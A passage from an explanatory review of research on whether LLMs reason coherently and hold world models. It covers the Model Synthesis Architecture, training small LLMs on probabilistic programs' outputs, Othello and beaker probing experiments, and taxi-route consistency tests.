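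The study also provides only indirect evidence about coherence. The eight linked questions could show whether one person's answers are consistent with each other, but the main analyses pool many people's answers and compare them with a system's answers one question at a time. The researchers leave open whether the MSA matches people's answers better because its own answers are coherent or because writing a program makes Llama focus on causes instead of the story's wording.

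### Limits of the comparison

The human data were noisy, with wide margins of error both for how much people agreed with each other and for how much the systems agreed with people. A system can therefore fall within the range of human disagreement without precisely modeling anyone's thinking.

The MSA's simulated participants were also too similar to one another. Its answers hardly changed when the short background replaced the full one, whereas people's did, especially in canoe racing. People seem to have filled in the missing details in different ways. Their responses also tended to concentrate on particular answers, while the MSA's were spread more smoothly. Llama's responses were concentrated like people's, but often on the wrong answer.

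The third experiment tested open-ended reasoning less broadly than its design suggests. From 81 comments, the researchers chose nine that were one sentence long and described a single athlete, which excluded remarks about the weather. The tournaments were also somewhat easier than those in the other experiments. Even so, the system had difficulty inventing concepts that weren't in its examples, such as the before and after in Kay's story, though it could rearrange the ones that were.

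Both measures show how closely a system's answers resemble people's, not whether they are correct. Peyton is fictional, and the story does not specify how often athletes slack off, so Peyton's true strength cannot be checked. Where a question does have a correct answer, a system that shares people's mistakes would score better on these measures than one that avoids them. That is appropriate for testing a theory of how people think, but sharing those mistakes would be a serious fault in a medical adviser.

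People's mistakes can be systematic enough for a program to reproduce. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that ask a solver to look at a few pairs of colored grids, infer the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. They started with a program that solved a puzzle correctly and had an LLM edit a few lines until the output matched a particular wrong answer. This method reproduced 49% of the human errors they analyzed and about half of the errors made by reasoning models, which are LLMs trained further to work through a problem before answering.

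Both people and models tended to use rules that were too simple or that fit only some of the examples. On one set of puzzles, the programs that reproduced people's wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct programs. The same procedure shortened programs by only 5% when its target was the correct answer. LeGris and colleagues caution that such a program describes the rule behind an answer, not how anyone arrived at it. The search was also given the wrong answer as its target, which is easier than predicting a mistake in advance. Still, some reasoning models evidently make the same kinds of mistakes as people, so it is too simple to contrast coherent people with brittle LLMs.

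### Reasoning models and the claim of brittleness

The Model Olympics did not include reasoning models. Wong and colleagues expected these models to do better on their own and to write better programs inside an MSA, but left open which improvement would be larger. In a later conference version, they again emphasize that the MSA beats the base LLM alone. The result therefore shows an advantage over Llama-3.1-70B that may not hold against the best models of late 2026.

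The 2022 results are more out of date, because LLMs have improved greatly since GPT-3. The brittleness claim now holds mostly in the sense that LLMs' abilities are uneven. Tenenbaum points to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which in December 2024 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high-school students on a hard mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. GPT-5.2's contest results were still uneven a year later, and its success on a hard problem did not guarantee success on an easier one. But contest problems require more than recalling a familiar answer, so it is no longer true that LLMs fail whenever a problem is new.

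Training may explain part of the unevenness. As Zhang and colleagues note, developers have mostly trained LLMs' reasoning on mathematics and code, where software can check an answer. Software can't check an estimate of Peyton's strength in the same way, because a good answer is a spread of probabilities that depends on assumptions the story leaves out.

### Training a network on the programs' answers

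Zhang and colleagues used probabilistic programs to supply the missing answers. They had an LLM invent more than 10,000 stories about sports, healthcare and other everyday subjects, and write a program for each, much as the MSA does. Running the programs produced a distribution of answers to each question. They then trained two small LLMs, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B, to produce those distributions themselves.

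Answers were whole numbers from 0 to 100. If a program gave the answer 36 a probability of 4%, training pushed the LLM to give "36" a 4% chance of being its next piece of text. The quantity that training reduces is

−Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the program's probability for answer k and qₖ is the LLM's. This sum is lowest when the two distributions match. After training, the LLM answers directly, without writing or running a program.

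On tournaments whose patterns of wins and losses had not appeared in training, the small Llama's R² with people rose from 0.509 to 0.775, about the same as the MSA's 0.769. An LLM trained only on sports also came closer to the programs' answers about patients. The LLMs improved less on outside tests when the researchers trained them on each program's average answer instead of the full distribution, so the uncertainty in the programs' answers was useful for training.

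The benefits on those outside tests were mainly in calibration, which is how well an LLM's confidence matches its accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama's accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%, but its average calibration error fell from 0.281 to 0.112.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model from Google. Its answers were further from the programs' answers than the small Llama's were before any training. It is hard to tell whether this shows brittleness, because each program contains an LLM's guesses about matters the story leaves open, such as how much effort varies, and Gemini may have made different but equally reasonable guesses. The researchers compared Gemini with the programs and not with people, so the result does not fill the gap left by the Model Olympics.

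In 2023, Wong and coauthors had acknowledged that a network might learn to approximate this kind of inference, and the training results suggest that it can, at least for short stories with numerical answers. Evidently, a system can match people about as well as the MSA does without running a program when it answers. But the programs were still essential, because they produced the answers the network learned from, and any bad assumptions in them would have passed into the training data.

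Training also doesn't guarantee coherence. In one check, the researchers edited a story in eight steps so that an athlete named Jamal looked stronger each time. The trained LLM's estimate of his strength kept rising, while the untrained LLM's estimate leveled off near the end. This is encouraging, but even the untrained LLM's estimate moved in the right direction, and the check followed only one answer through versions of one story. A stricter test would ask the trained LLM the earlier witness questions about Gabe and Josh and check whether its answers agree. Even an LLM that passed might have learned a good shortcut for turning wins and losses into numbers, without representing the tournament internally.

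## World models found inside language models

The Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA) keeps its world model outside the LLM, in code, but some researchers think LLMs already contain world models. They argue that text comes from a structured world, so a good enough predictor of text must come to model that world. Wong's coauthor Andreas explains this argument in *Language Models as World Models* (2024). A story describes a world that passes from one state to the next, and physics and social life determine which changes are possible. To predict the next sentence, it helps to infer the current state, work out what could happen next, and guess how a writer would describe it. Andreas suggests this may be the only really reliable way to predict it.

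In his example, Janet plans to buy Jack a toy top, and Penny objects that he already has one. In 2020, GPT-3 continued Penny's objection with the prediction that Jack will get a top. The sentence is grammatical and on topic but makes no sense. A record of who owns what would have prevented the mistake.

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument. Melanie Mitchell quotes him in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* as calling text "a projection of the world". She contrasts his view with that of skeptics such as Subbarao Kambhampati, who attributes much of LLMs' success to approximate retrieval from their training data.

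*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as board games. It proves that a network that allows every legal next step, and no illegal one, has recovered the rules completely. But a network that does this nearly perfectly may have recovered almost none of them. For example, Connect Four could be played with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game would make a legal move on more than 99% of possible boards, because the columns are rarely full.

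Whether LLMs have world models also depends on what the phrase means. It can mean at least four things:

- Someone can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover one fact from that activity.
- Changing this internal record changes the output to match.
- The system gives the same answers about a state whichever sequence of events led to it.
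- The system can build a model of a kind of situation it has not met before.

Wong's probabilistic models are meant to meet all four. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) call that sense of the term "very strong" and define a weaker one. Their definition requires a record of the current state but not the ability to simulate what happens next.

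### Reading the state

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a string of symbols, one for each of the 60 playable squares, with no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate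 was still only 0.02%, so memorized games cannot explain the result.

Next they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Simpler linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, were wrong at least 20% of the time. This left some doubt about whether the network itself represented the board, because a more powerful probe can partly reconstruct it on its own.

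Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed much of that doubt by changing the labels. The network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. The same black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, which is why a linear probe for "black" had failed. With the new labels, linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

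Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. They report up to 99% accuracy at matching a model's internal representations to the right positions on the board without any paired examples to learn from, which is a different task from the probes'. They also found that the seven models represented the board in similar ways. Both findings support the claim that the state is readable, but similarity between models does not show that any of them uses the board to choose a move.

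In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas looked inside models of ordinary language for readable representations of the situations a text describes. As Andreas describes the work, they gave two LLMs, BART and T5, texts about changing situations. One set described beakers of colored liquid and then gave instructions for pouring, mixing and emptying them. A linear probe recovered the complete final state of about 76% of the beakers. On text adventure games, it recovered 95% to 97% of objects' states.

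The beaker result is less impressive than it looks. Someone who assumed that no beaker ever changed would be right 63% of the time. Later researchers found that just noting which beakers the text says to empty gives most of the probe's accuracy. They wrote a harder version of the task, and modern LLMs could still do it, but mainly those whose training data included code.

A probe can also find structure that was already in the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words appear together contain a rough map of the world's cities. They therefore call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple probe cannot read it from the input, and "emergent" only if it is not an obvious part of the output either.

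### Changing the state

A network might record the board without using that record to predict moves. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity mid-prediction until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data contained no such boards, so the network was evidently relying on its record of the board and not on similar games.

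Nanda and colleagues got equally good results with a simpler edit, which added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's activity. They also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board. Simpler checks may be enough to find legal moves when few empty squares are left. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both a world model and shortcuts.

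Li, Nye and Andreas did a similar experiment with the beakers. They took one text that ends with the first beaker empty and another that ends with the second one empty, and combined the LLM's internal records of the two empty beakers. Although neither text leaves both beakers empty, the instructions the LLM then wrote usually fit a world in which both were.

In later work, Andreas and his students edited what the LLM GPT-J had learned about real people. After they changed its representation of Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, the LLM wrote that he worked for Apple. Such edits sometimes worked even when stating the same thing in the prompt had not. But the edit changed only the representation of Pichai's name, so the LLM would still name Pichai if asked who runs Google. Andreas compares this to cutting out a piece of a map, pasting it elsewhere, and expecting the rest of the map to adjust.

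### Different routes to the same state

After the Pichai edit, an LLM gives inconsistent answers, the kind of failure that concerns Wong. In their 2025 paper, Wong and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues as evidence that the world models inside LLMs are fragile.

Vafa and colleagues mainly studied networks trained on taxi routes. If two taxis reach the same corner of Manhattan by different streets and are going to the same address, the same routes are open to both. A network with a coherent map should therefore accept the same continuations for both.

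To test this, the researchers generated 30 complete continuations for one taxi, using only turns to which the network gave a probability above 1%. Then they checked whether the network also gave each of those turns a probability above 1% for the other taxi. A single mismatch counted as a failure for that pair. They also tested whether the network could tell different states apart.

They trained networks on three kinds of route between real intersections: the shortest path, the shortest path with simulated traffic, and random wandering. They also tested two of the original Othello networks, one trained on random games and one on championship games. The table shows the results beside the older measures. The Othello figures in the first two columns come from Li and colleagues.

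| Training data | Legal next step | State read by probe | Same-state test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Taxi, random routes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Othello, random games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

All three taxi networks nearly always chose a legal turn, and a probe could usually identify the taxi's location. But even the best network passed the same-state test only half the time. It scored 100% when the researchers compared just the next turn instead of whole routes, so its inconsistencies appeared only after that turn.

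Such a strict test might fail a network that has a good map but makes occasional mistakes. To check whether this had happened, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that each network's routes implied. The maps contained impossible streets, some of which would have needed flyovers. The researchers then added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's own mistakes. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional random mistakes do not explain the taxi results.

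Incoherence also caused practical failures. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones chosen at random, the Othello network trained on championship games finished 5% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games.

That second network is important evidence against reading the study as a general verdict on emergent world models, because it learned only by prediction and passed nearly every version of the test. The difference seems to come from the data. Random games visit many positions that good players avoid, and they reach the same position through many different sequences of moves. The random games also outnumbered the championship games by more than 100 to one, so variety may not be the only cause. But more data alone is not enough, since the simulated-traffic network trained on about ten times as many routes as the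 shortest-path network and did no better on the same-state test.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general LLMs on puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3 and A is in seat 1" describe the same arrangement, so an LLM should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on a test of this consistency. The best of the eight LLMs, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53.

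These scores are harder to interpret than the taxi results. The researchers tried five further statements for each pair of descriptions, and an LLM failed if its judgments differed on any of them. Suppose an LLM judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. Its two judgments of a statement will agree 82% of the time, and it will pass all five comparisons only 37% of the time. A low score may therefore reflect careless judgments as much as the lack of a world model. Careless judgments still matter for Wong's purposes, because a probabilistic program would treat the two descriptions alike. But all eight LLMs date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

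Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object to judging world models by behavior at all. A lookup table could give perfect answers about tic-tac-toe, but few people would say it had a model of the game. This is a fair point about what is inside a network, but someone who relies on the network's answers has more reason to care whether those answers are consistent. Behavioral tests also work on LLMs whose owners keep their internal workings private. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that outsiders cannot probe these models.

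### Models of new situations

None of the Othello results shows a network building a model of a new kind of situation. The edited boards were new, but the rules were the same. The network learned from millions of games, written in 60 symbols, about one small world in which the moves determine everything. Ordinary text describes many worlds, leaves most of each one out, and is sometimes false. An LLM has to work out which world a text is about and what matters in it, which the Othello network never has to do.

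Yuan and Søgaard used larger models but also trained them on Othello moves. Earlier training on language gave little help and often hurt. GPT-2 made illegal moves 13.6% of the time after training on language and then on championship games, compared with 5.6% after training on the games alone. The models also had more trouble looking ahead. On the full set of random games, every model had an error below 0.1% when predicting one move, but between 2.8% and 6.2% when predicting two in a row. The study shows that many network designs can learn a board from moves, but not that LLMs get such models from text.

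The beaker experiments are closer to ordinary language, but they also cover a narrow subject. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call what they found a "local" world model, because there is no evidence that the same LLM uses it when processing text about other subjects. They suspect that local models are the most researchers can hope to find in a general-purpose system. This is fairly close to Wong's position, since the MSA's models are also local.

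Andreas treats having a world model as a matter of degree. A map of the solar system can show how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can also show when the next eclipse will happen. Neither can show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, because that requires a full simulation of the physics. In 2024 Andreas placed LLMs between maps and orreries when they simply produce text, and higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. Reasoning models now write out such steps at length, so his estimate for plain text generation probably understates what current systems can do.

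Engineers have also begun to use LLMs directly as simulators. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system called WebDreamer, in which an LLM predicts in words what each possible action on a web page would do before the system chooses one. This worked substantially better than just reacting to each page. Another system, WorldLLM, comes closer to Wong's design. It writes hypotheses in plain English about how its environment changes and uses Bayesian inference to revise them based on experience. Together the hypotheses form an explicit model that a person can read, though it is not a program. *World Models* also warns that world models made only of language have significant limitations.

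### Where the views meet

Emergent world models do not contradict Wong's theory. In 2023 Wong and colleagues said that an LLM might implicitly carry out computations like those in their theory, and suggested probing LLMs to find out. Andreas has worked on both sides of the question, and in *Language Models as World Models?* (2025) he attributes some of the disagreement to terminology.

But the probing results so far do not show the kind of computation Wong describes. The moves in an Othello game determine the board, so the network never has to weigh possible boards against each other, which Wong's probabilistic models would do.

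The tug-of-war example suggests an experiment. Researchers could tell an LLM that Gabe has beaten Josh, using the earlier assumptions, including Josh being lazy 10% of the time. The LLM should estimate a 0.85 probability that Gabe is strong. The researchers would then find the LLM's internal record of Josh's effort in that match and change it to "lazy". If the LLM reasons with a coherent model, its estimate for Gabe should fall to 0.50, and its forecast for a rematch should change accordingly. Repeating this with an unfamiliar sport would test whether the LLM can build such a model for a new situation.

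Even if LLMs failed to form coherent world models, they would not necessarily need a separate engine. Andreas would like developers to train networks to accept everything that follows from the statements they accept. He said in 2024 that existing training methods clearly did not achieve this. The Othello network trained on random games shows that prediction alone can produce near-perfect coherence in a small world with plentiful, varied data. No training set can cover every possible situation, and Wong's approach is designed for situations missing from the data. But the MSA relies on an LLM to decide what belongs in each program, so it too depends on how much the LLM has learned about the world.
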